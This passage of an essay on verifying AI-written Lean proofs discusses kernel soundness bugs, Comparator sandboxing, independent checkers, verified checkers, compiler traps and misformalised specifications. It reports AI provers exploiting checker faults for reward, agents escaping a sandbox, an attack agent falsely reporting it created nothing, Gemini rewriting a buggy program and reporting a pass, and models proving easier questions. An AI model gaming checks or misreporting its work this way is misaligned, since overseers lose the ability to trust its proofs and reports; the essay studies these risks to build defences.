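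These distinctions matter when judging the method by its record. DeMillo and Lipton group the false Collatz proof with attacks that got unverified code and false axioms past Lean's auditing commands. A better kernel wouldn't prevent those attacks. The hospital can guard against some of them by restricting which axioms proofs may use, but that doesn't protect it from a fault in the kernel.

### Why honest use is a poor guide to hostile use

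A proof checker has its own specification, which is that it should accept only genuine proofs. Each proof that somebody submits tests this on one text. Decades of use have provided an enormous number of tests, but they cover only a small part of the range of possible texts, because people write definitions that make sense to them and their search programs produce proofs in a few regular styles.

The Collatz fault lay outside that range. If someone had written the faulty definition in Lean's normal notation, Lean would have shown an error message before the definition reached the kernel. Exploiting the fault required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel, so mathematicians could have used Lean for another decade without encountering it.

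An AI that learns to write proofs may not stay within that range either. Developers often train such systems with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce texts like those that scored well. If the score depends only on whether the checker accepts the text, a text that exploits a fault in the checker scores as high as a genuine proof.

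Suppose that one attempt in a million triggers a fault in a proof checker. A mathematician who submits a thousand proofs has about a 0.1% chance of encountering it, and would probably report the strange result. A model that makes ten million attempts during training will trigger it about ten times. Each time, training will make the model more likely to do so again, so the rate may soon be far higher than one in a million. If the model is trying to prove a false statement, no genuine proof exists, so the only successes training can reinforce are those that exploit a fault.

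A model can cheat without intending to or knowing that it has. The invalid DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs of 2025, in which a failed search command left a hidden gap, may be an early example. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) counts at least three such proofs, which DeepSeek had claimed as solutions to benchmark problems. Two of them came from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The paper predicts that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs that used one loophole can't establish so broad a claim, but they show that a faulty proof can pass an evaluation and appear in a company's published results.

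*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, by two practitioners called Max and Thomas, raises the same concern about OpenAI's discoveries. Lean's release notes attribute the three faults in 4.34.0 to adversarial testing. Max considers it unclear whether OpenAI found all the faults it reported through deliberate searches or found some because its models exploited them for reward during training. If its models did exploit any, an AI has already learned to get false proofs past Lean's kernel without anyone asking it to.

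An AI that wanted the hospital to install a dangerous controller could also search deliberately for faults in the proof checker, as OpenAI's agent did when it built its two proofs of False. Hulin, Gopinathan and Selsam reported the faults they knew about, so Lean's developers could repair them, but a hostile AI would have good reason to keep a fault secret until it needed it. The public record contains only disclosed faults, so we can't tell from it how many others are already being exploited.

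### Is the approach failing, or are people repairing it?

DeMillo and Lipton take what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" as evidence that the approach is failing. They think it exposed the same weakness they had criticised in program verification. One small, heavily audited program checks every proof, and people build later proofs on whatever it accepts, so a single fault can undermine a great deal of work. They also quote the claim on Lean's home page that its minimal kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", a guarantee that no program with a record of soundness bugs can offer.

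Other people see a system that its developers and users are repairing in public. The developers explained each fault in the release notes and fixed the most damaging one within an hour of the report. They also added checks against mistakes nobody had yet exploited. Version 4.34.0, for instance, verifies some of the rules that the kernel itself generates for new data types. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. Paulson, whose system Isabelle competes with Lean, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog Machine Logic that he was not gloating. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and for all he knew they would find "a new and monstrous bug" the next day.

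One false theorem can corrupt later ones, but people can often undo the damage. After each public repair to Lean, users can recheck their old proofs and discard any that fail, along with everything that depended on them. This protects mathematicians, who can withdraw a theorem, more than it protects the hospital. The hospital can also recheck its proof after each new release, but by then it may have treated patients for months with a machine that the old checker wrongly approved.

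We can't tell from the number of repairs which view is right. Eight discoveries in eight weeks could mean that hundreds of faults remain, or that people have found most of them. Repeating the search with equally capable models, to see whether they find fewer faults each time, would give stronger evidence. Even then, a new feature could introduce another fault, as happened when developers made Lean's kernel faster.

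Meanwhile, people are relying on Lean for larger claims. De Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations has hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. He said members of the community had run it through checkers they built themselves, and it passed. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof answers the original question.

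On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers ran it through their checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. The article argues that people can cross-check such results because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That argument is reasonable for accidental errors, but in July one false proof passed two checkers by exploiting a different fault in each, and a fault that the developers fixed in September was present in both checkers.

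Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a flawed proof will get past experts. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and people take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a fault in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. Max expects to win because developers have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, and he thinks reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat.

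Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, also expects AI systems to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat. He thinks experts will probably notice quickly, because an exploit that works on the kernel tends to fail when people examine it in another way. In the Collatz case, writing the faulty definition out as ordinary source code produced an error, and Lean's editor failed when someone tried to inspect it. Thomas is more worried about exploits hidden in very large proofs, since AI systems can easily write 100 million lines. The hospital would be in a worse position than the mathematicians he has in mind, because its proof would also be very long but would settle no famous problem, so experts would have little reason to look at it.

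## Can the checker itself be made trustworthy?

Nobody can guarantee that a proof checker has no faults, but the hospital can make them much harder to exploit. It can keep the AI's programs away from the checker, run several checkers on the same proof, or use a checker that someone has proved correct. All of these measures still rely on compilers and chips.

### Keeping the AI's programs away from the checker

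A Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, so a hostile author could tamper with the check. In May 2025 Rute proposed an official Lean tool that would take the finished proof out of that environment and compare it with a statement somebody else had written. Two volunteers had already built working prototypes. Lean's developers later built Comparator, originally to judge AI-written proofs in a series of mathematics competitions.

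To use it, the hospital writes a file that states the theorem `beam_safe` and leaves the proof blank. The AI supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, Comparator then takes these steps:

1. It processes both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a file's programs can change very little on the computer.
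2. It exports the definitions and proofs as plain data that cannot run.
3. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, are the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms the hospital has approved.
5. It has Lean's kernel check everything in the AI's export again from the beginning.

The comparison in step 3 stops an author from getting a proof accepted by giving a familiar symbol a new meaning. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), which formalises results in number theory, reports a small test of this comparison. When the mathematicians changed a constant in the trusted statement from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812, Comparator rejected the proof.

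The fresh check in step 5 catches proofs that avoided the kernel the first time, but it doesn't catch faults in the kernel. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which verifies programs that run on a blockchain, notes the same limit in a similar recheck. It also relies on its own script to list axioms, because Lean's `#print axioms` command can miss some that a theorem inherits through imported data types.

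Comparator's guarantee also holds only if the hospital's staff have not compiled the AI's file beforehand, because a program in that file could have altered their copy of the statement. The work on quadratic fields reused files compiled earlier outside the sandbox. This weakens the guarantee against a hostile author, although the kernels still checked the proof.

The sandbox must also be secure. OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested isolated environment in July 2026, and Comparator's instructions include a safeguard against a known weakness in its sandbox software. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI systems to settle conjectures, adds a further barrier by running the AI and Comparator in separate containers without network access and giving Comparator a clean copy of Lean. For extreme cases, Niels Voss suggested in the discussion of Rute's proposal that people check the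 exported proof on a computer that has never run the author's programs.

The Lean Language Reference calls Comparator the "gold standard", but says its users must still trust Lean's logic and kernel, Comparator itself, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement. The hospital needs to take particular care if the AI writes the controller as well as the proof, because the hospital would then have to leave the controller's definition blank for the AI to fill in. Comparator checks that the definition has the right name and type and uses no forbidden axioms, but it can't check whether the definition is what the hospital had in mind. Reservoir therefore advises having another verifier, possibly a person, look at every definition filled in this way.

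### Using several checkers

Comparator can run nanoda as well as Lean's official kernel. A false proof then has to get past both, so the hospital needs only one of them to be correct. The hospital could also check the exported file with other programs. In February, Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, three of them complete. By mid-November the arena listed more than a dozen, in languages that included Rust, Haskell and C#, and at least eleven could check all of Mathlib.

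How much a second checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that checkers A and B each accept one bad proof in a thousand. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is

P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A does).

Suppose checkers A and B each accept one bad proof in a thousand. If their faults are independent, both accept one bad proof in a million. If B is a copy of A, it accepts every bad proof that A accepts, so running it adds nothing. If B shares the fault behind one in ten of the bad proofs that A accepts, both accept about one bad proof in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their faults were independent.

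Some of Lean's checkers are not independent of each other. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page of test results, says that Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the official C++ kernel and that it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs. In those results, lean4lean gave the wrong verdict on 7 of the arena's 150 invalid proofs. The arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a modified copy of another checker, nanoda, so a hospital that ran both would mostly be running the same code twice.

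Programmers who share no code can still make the same mistakes, because they tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. On a million test inputs, several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Checkers for Lean can also share errors because Lean has no complete mathematical specification of its current rules. Anyone writing a checker has to learn some of the rules from the official kernel's behaviour, and may copy its errors.

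The one-in-a-million figure assumes that bad proofs arrive at random, so it doesn't hold against a hostile prover, even if the checkers' faults are independent. An AI can search for bad proofs that both checkers accept, and training can make even a rare success more common. The AI could also exploit a different fault in each checker with a single file, as the false Collatz proof did.

More checkers still make the AI's task harder, especially if it doesn't know which ones the hospital will use. The hospital could choose the checkers at random after it receives the proof and investigate any disagreement instead of taking a majority vote. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware project whose three checkers, built by three AI agents, disagreed twice, giving warnings that a single checker could not have provided.

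### Proving a checker correct

A checker is a program, so people can prove it correct like any other. The proof covers inputs that no tester thought of and no AI has yet tried.

Candle comes closest to a complete proof of this kind for a full proof assistant. It reimplements HOL Light, the system in which Hales's team did most of the Flyspeck proof, in a programming language called CakeML, which has a compiler that people have also proved correct. The proof therefore applies to the machine code that runs, as well as to Candle's source code. One of Candle's authors is Ramana Kumar, who published the false Collatz proof. Two other projects apply the same idea to Rocq and Lean:

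| Checker | What its authors have proved | Where they proved it | What users must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | Its machine code produces only theorems that follow by the rules of higher-order logic | In HOL4, another assistant for higher-order logic | HOL4 is sound, and the descriptions of the processor and of input and output are accurate |
| MetaRocq | Its checker agrees with a written specification of most of Rocq's logic | In Rocq | Rocq's kernel is sound, every calculation in the logic ends, and the translation into a runnable program is right |
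| Lean4Lean | Parts of its checker follow a written version of Lean's rules | In Lean | Lean's kernel is sound, and the parts without proofs are right |

Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, none of these proofs can show that the logic is consistent without making further assumptions. The further proof that Candle's theorems are true assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists. MetaRocq's assumption that every calculation ends has a similar role, because it implies that Rocq's logic is consistent.

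The gaps in Lean4Lean matter more in practice. Its proofs don't yet cover some complicated data type definitions, and the bug that allowed the false Collatz proof was in how those definitions were handled. A finished proof would probably have exposed the bug. Candle has no such gap, but it can't read Lean proofs, so to use it the hospital would have to ask the AI for a proof in higher-order logic.

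DeMillo and Lipton's regress argument applies here, because HOL4 checked the proof about Candle and we still have to trust HOL4's kernel. But verifying Candle has changed what the AI can attack. The hospital would send every untrusted proof to Candle and none to HOL4, which had to check only one fixed proof by known authors. A fault in HOL4 would matter only if that proof had relied on it, and other people can examine the proof or redo it in another system.

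This reply is weaker if an AI wrote the proof that the checker is correct. A hostile AI could try to exploit a fault in HOL4 to have a defective checker accepted as correct, and then get any number of false proofs past it.

### A checker inside Linux

AI tools have helped people build a verified checker for an operating system. Linux lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into its core. These descend from the packet filters that Necula and Lee verified in the 1990s. Linux checks each program before running it, but the check is crude and rejects many safe programs.

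In an example from *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), a program has 800 bytes of space. It writes *u* bytes at the beginning, then at most 800 − *u* bytes after them, so it can never run past the end. Linux's analysis establishes that *u* and 800 − *u* are each between 0 and 800, but it doesn't record that one determines the other. It therefore calculates that the writes might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step proof can supply the missing fact that *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

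A research system called BCF already let users send such proofs to a checker inside Linux, written in about 5,000 lines of C. When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise that checker, they found 13 faults. For some proof steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the proof's author supplied. Another fault was a rule for comparing products that holds for ordinary whole numbers but can fail for the fixed-size numbers computers use. With signed eight-bit numbers, for instance, 64 × 2 comes out as −128. Cai and colleagues noticed this fault when they could not prove the rule correct. They then used the false equation it allowed to build a 13-step "proof" that the old checker accepted for every safety condition.

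Their replacement, Keel, is about 6,600 lines of C. They proved in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the violation in question is impossible, that it never misuses memory, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input. The running-time proof matters because an attacker could otherwise stall the computer with a small certificate that takes a long time to check. Keel rejected the forged certificates, and inside Linux it was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall. Connecting the C code to the simpler version of the checker in Lean took 52,398 lines of proof, and the limits on time and memory took another 12,863.

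Keel's users must still trust Lean's kernel, the C compiler, the program that prints the C code, and the descriptions of C and Linux that the proofs use. They must also trust the part of Linux that works out the condition each proof must establish.

Cai and colleagues designed Keel and chose the theorems, while Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the checker and its proofs. The researchers say they don't rely on the AI tools for the proofs' correctness, because Lean checked every proof. This division of labour is sound if Lean's kernel checked the proofs correctly. The proofs are fixed and public, so anyone who doubts the kernel can run them through other checkers.

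### Can an AI write the checker?

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) gave AI a much larger role. His agents, nearly all of them copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every line of code and proof for a set of checkers. The checkers examine certificates from SAT solvers and related programs that verification tools use. For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers, one verified in Isabelle and one written in Rust and verified with Verus. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the generated code or proofs.

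Tegmark and Omohundro's rule was that AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Philipp's project breaks this rule as worded. But the rule is meant to let people rely on a checker without trusting an AI, and the verified parts of Philipp's checkers largely allow that. For one common type of SAT certificate, a person reviews a specification of 26 lines in Isabelle and 276 lines of matching definitions for Verus, while the agents' code and proofs run to about 9,000 lines. Isabelle's kernel, which people wrote, confirmed that the Isabelle checker meets its specification, so people don't have to trust the agents about that.

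The Rust checkers needed a further check because Verus, which verified them, relies on z3, a large solver that has had soundness bugs. Philipp had z3 produce a certificate for each answer it gave during that verification, then ran the Rust checkers on the certificates. Relying on the Rust checkers alone would have been circular, but a checker built in Isabelle also accepted every certificate. Checking the certificates does not catch faults in the part of Verus that interprets the Rust code, and Philipp knows of three such faults that let Verus verify false claims.

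Checkers written by people can be unreliable too. Philipp's project found faults in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, which SAT researchers use widely. Drat-trim read −010 as −8, because an old programming convention treats numbers that begin with zero as base 8, and so it accepted a "proof" that a solvable problem had no solution.

That fault was in the code that reads the input, and Philipp's own checkers are weakest in similar places. Their trusted base includes up to about 9,800 lines of code that AI agents wrote and no person read, mainly parsers (programs that turn a text file into formulas), code that prints the verdict, and tools that police the agents. To compensate, Philipp relied on tests and independent implementations. He had no second implementation for one parser, so he introduced 18 deliberate errors to see whether the agents' tests would catch them. The tests missed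 15, including one that made the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". New tests now catch all 18.

A proof about the rest of the program may mean little if the code that prints the verdict is wrong. In an early version, swapping two instructions would make the checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and Verus would still accept the program. After Philipp's agents extended the proof to cover that mistake, an AI agent he had told to attack the system found another way to change the printed verdict. It then reported that it had created nothing. In a later test with prepared attacks, the verified checkers rejected every false SAT certificate, but the tools that police the agents had six gaps. The agents fixed the gaps, but an agent could still disable the tools because they run under the same user account as the agents.

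So the rule still makes sense for any code that people must trust without a proof. If an AI wrote the parser and nobody read it, the AI could make it misread a specification in a way that only the AI would exploit in its later proofs. The hospital could let an AI write the verified part of a checker, have people write or carefully read the parser and the printing code, and check the proofs with a kernel that the AI did not write. It should also have a different AI write the controller. Philipp's agents reviewed one another's work, but he warns that they could share blind spots because they came from one family of models.

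### Compilers and chips

The hospital may read a checker's source code, but its computer runs machine code produced by a compiler. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed why reading source code may not be enough. He described a compiler with two hidden instructions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret way in. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both hidden instructions. An attacker can then delete the instructions from the compiler's source code, and anyone who compiles the clean source with the corrupted compiler will still get a corrupted compiler.

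An attacker could target a proof checker in the same way, using a compiler that makes the finished checker accept any proof containing a certain word. In a chat between Beffara, Carneiro and Breitner (2023), Vincent Beffara asked whether anyone wanted to implement Thompson's idea in Lean 4. Much of Lean 4 is written in Lean and compiled by an earlier version of itself, so such a trap could in principle survive from one version to the next.

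David Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for such traps. Suppose the hospital has a suspect compiler *A*, its source code, and an unrelated compiler *T*.

1. Use *T* to compile *A*'s source code. Call the result *B*.
2. Use *B* to compile *A*'s source code again. Call the result *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B* may contain different machine instructions from *A* because a different compiler made it. But if *A* was faithfully compiled from its source code, the two should behave the same way. *A* compiles that source code into a copy of itself, so *B* should produce a copy of *A* too, which means its output, *C*, should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains a trap that isn't in its source code, *C* will lack the trap and the comparison will fail. *T* may have faults, as long as they don't affect how it compiles this source code. The test also requires compilers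 that always produce the same output from the same input. Passing it shows only that *A* matches its source code, which someone still has to read.

Users of Candle can avoid much of this problem, because the CakeML compiler's machine code was worked out inside a proof in HOL4. Philipp takes a precaution that requires less work, which is to put his Isabelle and Rust checkers through unrelated compilers, so that a trap in one compiler would affect only one checker in each pair.

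Some Lean proofs depend much more on compilers. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), which proves the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply certain small matrices, used compiled code for its largest calculations because it ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the kernel. Readers therefore have to trust Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. Lean also doesn't check that the compiled code came from the definitions in the theorem. Other researchers have proved the result with the kernel alone.

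Chips make mistakes too. In 2021 engineers at Google reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines occasionally calculated wrongly without warning. Radiation can also change a bit in memory. Most such errors would crash the checker or make it reject a good proof, because only a few bits could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Random errors on separate computers are close to independent, so if one run in a million accepted a bad proof because of such an error, two runs on different machines would both do so about once in a trillion.

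Design faults are different, because every chip of the same model has them. Intel's Pentium processor of the early 1990s gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and repeating the calculation on another Pentium gave the same wrong answer. The hospital should therefore use processors from different manufacturers, as Pollack suggested in 1997. An AI might find a design fault and write a proof that triggers it, whereas it can't arrange for radiation to strike a particular bit.

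### The wager

The bet that Max and Thomas announced in September 2026 tests most of these defences at once, because a flawed proof has to pass Comparator and then go undetected by experts for 48 hours. They disagree mainly about how quickly the experts would notice the flaw.

Max's work in computer security taught him not to assume that any system is secure. Attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips, and he can imagine a harmless-looking proof step corrupting the checker's memory. He also doubts that reviewers will help much, since people struggle to read deliberately obscure code and the text under review can trick AI reviewers. A model that had learned during training to get past both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool many people too.

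Thomas does not think the software is reliable either, but he believes an attack would be hard to hide. A proof that exploits a fault in the kernel has to pass through Comparator's exported file, which can't run programs. Experts can load that file into a clean copy of Lean and examine it however they like. Code that interferes with Lean's normal workings tends to stand out, even when an AI writes it in an unfamiliar style. He is also counting on many experienced people wanting to look. He admits that he has thought less about mistakes in the trusted statement, which Comparator can't detect.

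If Max wins, people will know that a false proof can go undetected for at least two days despite the recommended tool and expert attention. They would learn less from a win for Thomas, because Max can collect only if somebody eventually finds the flaw. A false proof that fooled everyone for the whole year would count in Thomas's favour.

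## Does the proved statement say what we meant?

A faultless proof checker will still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A formal statement is misformalised if its meaning differs from what its author or reader intended. This can happen even with a task as simple as sorting a list.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that for every input, no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. The AI could return a program that always outputs an empty list. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the program meets the specification, and the proof takes one line.

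The programmer could add that the output must be as long as the input, but then the AI could return a list of zeros. If the input and output must also contain the same values, the AI can still mishandle repeated numbers. For the input 3, 1, 3, the output 1, 1, 3 is in order, has the right length and contains the same two values. To fix this, the programmer can require each value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. The table shows which outputs each version of the specification allows for the input 3, 1, 3.

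| Requirement besides correct order | Empty list | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Same length | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Same length and same values | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Each value occurs equally often | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

The last version allows only one output for any list of numbers, but it may still be too weak for other data. If the hospital sorts patients by appointment time and two have the same time, the specification allows either order. If staff expect whoever registered first to come first, somebody has to add that requirement, because the checker can't detect that it is missing.

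### Theorems that cover no cases

A statement can also fail because nothing meets its conditions. Suppose the programmer wants to verify the step of a sorting program that takes a list whose first number is the largest and moves that number to the end. They write, "for every non-empty list in which every number is smaller than the first, this step moves the first number to the end". But the first number is itself in the list and isn't smaller than itself, so no list meets the condition and the theorem covers no cases.

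Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. "If *A*, then *B*" is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false, so if *A* is never true, the statement is true whatever *B* is. The checker would accept a proof of the programmer's theorem even if the step deleted the list.

The same mistake could make the hospital's proof worthless. Suppose the specification assumes that the filter's position sensor always gives a reading from 1 to 100, while a definition elsewhere counts the filter as "out" when the reading is 0. The filter is then never out in any run that the theorem covers. The AI could prove that the beam never fires without the filter, and the proof would not need to mention any of the controller's 40,000 instructions. The assumption and the definition each look reasonable alone, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

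### Familiar words and easier questions

Definitions can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives 0, so 200 − 2,000 is 0. Suppose the hospital requires that the prescribed dose minus the delivered dose is 0 when a treatment ends. In ordinary arithmetic, this means that the patient received exactly the prescribed dose. But if the AI writes the doses as natural numbers, any overdose also meets the requirement, including 2,000 units delivered to a patient who was prescribed 200.

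An AI may also replace the intended claim with an easier one. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) describes models that rewrite a question to make it easier to prove, without proving that the new question is equivalent to the old one. He calls this bug "particularly insidious" and says the two questions are sometimes not equivalent.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which an early version of Google's Gemini was given a sorting program with a deliberate fault and asked to write a test that would check it on many inputs. Gemini wrote the test, but it also rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version, and reported that the program had passed. A proof about the rewritten program would also have been valid, but useless for checking the original.

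The post also describes a subtler case, in which someone translates Python programs into Lean and proves that the translation preserves their meaning. If the proof assumes that every program finishes, it doesn't apply to programs that run forever, which may be the ones with the fault. The assumption is consistent and most programs meet it, but it excludes cases that the reader cares about.

### An audit of AI-written proofs

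Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined proofs published with three AI provers. They argue that the success rates people report for such systems mix up three questions: whether the proofs are genuine, whether the formal statements match the original problems, and whether any of the problems are vacuous. Their software makes four checks:

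- It inspects the axioms that each proof uses.
- It searches the proof for banned commands.
- It probes the statement with its negation and with possible counterexamples.
- It scores how well the formal statement matches the problem in ordinary language.

The audit covered 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, all of problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. None of the proofs contained a `sorry`, and all 635 passed an axiom check that trusts Lean's compiler. Under a stricter rule that excludes compiled calculations, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of Kimina's 197 passed. The third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be audited because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were only the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

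The formal statements did less well than the proofs. Among the miniF2F test problems that DeepSeek's system proved, the matching score flagged 15.2% of the formal statements as differing from the original problem. The benchmark supplies these statements, and DeepSeek's system only has to prove them, so the mismatches are mostly evidence of how hard it is to formalise a problem, whoever does it.

The 15.2% is only an estimate, because the score comes from a language model that compares the meanings of two texts and can flag a good statement or miss a bad one. It is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found when they judged statements by hand for another project, ReForm, though the two methods might have flagged different statements. If the true rate is near 15%, a specification of 20 such statements would contain about three wrong ones, and the checker could accept proofs of all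 20.

### Twelve statements for 249 pages

Checking statements is still far less work than checking proofs. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

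noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the manuscripts run to 249 pages, while a file published with the proofs lists only twelve main statements. That is about one statement for every 21 pages. For each one, the file gives its name in Lean, where to find it and which axioms it uses. The main proof files contain no `sorry`. Other files do, but deliberately, because they hold the blank statements that Comparator needs.

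The same file lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", which noze takes to mean that peer review had not yet begun. In May, by contrast, OpenAI had sent the proof of a single result privately to mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper. They could judge both the argument and the question it answered, but people could not do this for every result at the rate AI now produces them.

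The October release was much larger. Kang and Kim found 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's catalogue on 9 October, and the formalisations in its list had the review status "unchecked". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation. There are fewer main results than manuscripts because one result can have several proofs or consequences. Lean may accept the proof in an "unchecked" formalisation, but no one has yet checked whether the theorem in the file is the one the manuscript describes.

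Early corrections suggest that people need to check whether a proved statement says what was meant. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument that all three depended on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed that mistake. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, in some cases to correct what they claimed or to clarify their hypotheses. If someone formalises a claim with the wrong hypotheses and that version is provable, Lean will accept the proof.

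A proved statement may not always have an intended question to compare it with. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's inquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, no human wrote those questions down before the AI formalised them, so a reader can judge only whether a statement is interesting, not whether it matches what someone meant to ask.

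Reading the accompanying paper can't replace reading the formal statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who studied the paper were therefore not checking the argument that Lean had checked.

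### Why a short statement can take long to read

Twelve statements may take longer to read than their length suggests, because they use terms that other files define. For example, the October catalogue has a formal statement, about a line long, that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, is never zero when the real part of its input is greater than 7/8. To understand that line, a reader has to know how Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines the zeta function. Mathlib builds it from a more general function, whose definition uses integrals and complex numbers, which have their own definitions. Kang and Kim point out that only people who read these definitions can settle whether they match what number theorists mean.

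Even a good definition can have unexpected consequences. The zeta function has no value at 1, where it grows without limit, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Mathlib's definition happens to give about −0.98 there. If it had given 0, the statement in OpenAI's catalogue would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

The number of definitions a reader must check grows quickly with each level. If a statement used three definitions, each of those used three more, and so on for five levels, the reader would have 363 to check. In practice the number is smaller because definitions share many of their parts, and thousands of people have already used the common ones in Mathlib. But perhaps only the AI has used the definitions it wrote last week for the hospital.

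The specification `beam_safe` might be a single line that uses the term `FullPower`. Suppose someone thinking in milliamps defined `FullPower` as "current above 50", but the controller's data is in amps. A real beam current of 0.06 amps would then never count as full power, and the theorem would be vacuous. The person who approves the specification also needs to read that definition, even if the specification itself looks correct.

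*Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* describes two Lean projects in which a person chooses each theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement, while AI agents write the proofs and review their own output. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends the same division of work: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." He thinks deciding what to ask may be the part people can't outsource.

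### Can anyone specify "no harm"?

People who want a safe system may not be able to say exactly what they want, whereas a mathematician usually knows what theorem they want. Some requirements are harder to state than others.

"No unauthorised access" looks feasible to specify formally. An engineer can define a set of users, a set of files and a table of permissions that may change over time. In every run, the system must send a file's contents to a user only if the table permits it at that moment. This specification doesn't rule out an intruder using a stolen password, or a user working out a file's contents from how long a search takes. But engineers know about these problems, and can either add requirements or state that the proof doesn't cover them.

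"No harm to people" has no equivalent of the permission table. Radiotherapy damages healthy tissue to kill a tumour, so whether a dose harms the patient depends on the disease, the alternatives and what the patient wants. Even much simpler concepts are hard to define. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about three million numbers, and nobody can write a formula that determines from them whether the picture shows a dog. The best definition anyone has is a neural network trained on photographs. A proof that a system always agrees with the network would not show that the system recognises dogs correctly, because it would repeat the network's mistakes.

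Writing the specification is a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which leaves that task to people. They don't need to trust the AI that writes the proof, but they may first need an AI to help write the specification. Rules that people write themselves might be enough for systems near human ability. More capable systems might need a specification closer to a full account of what people want, which nobody knows how to write.

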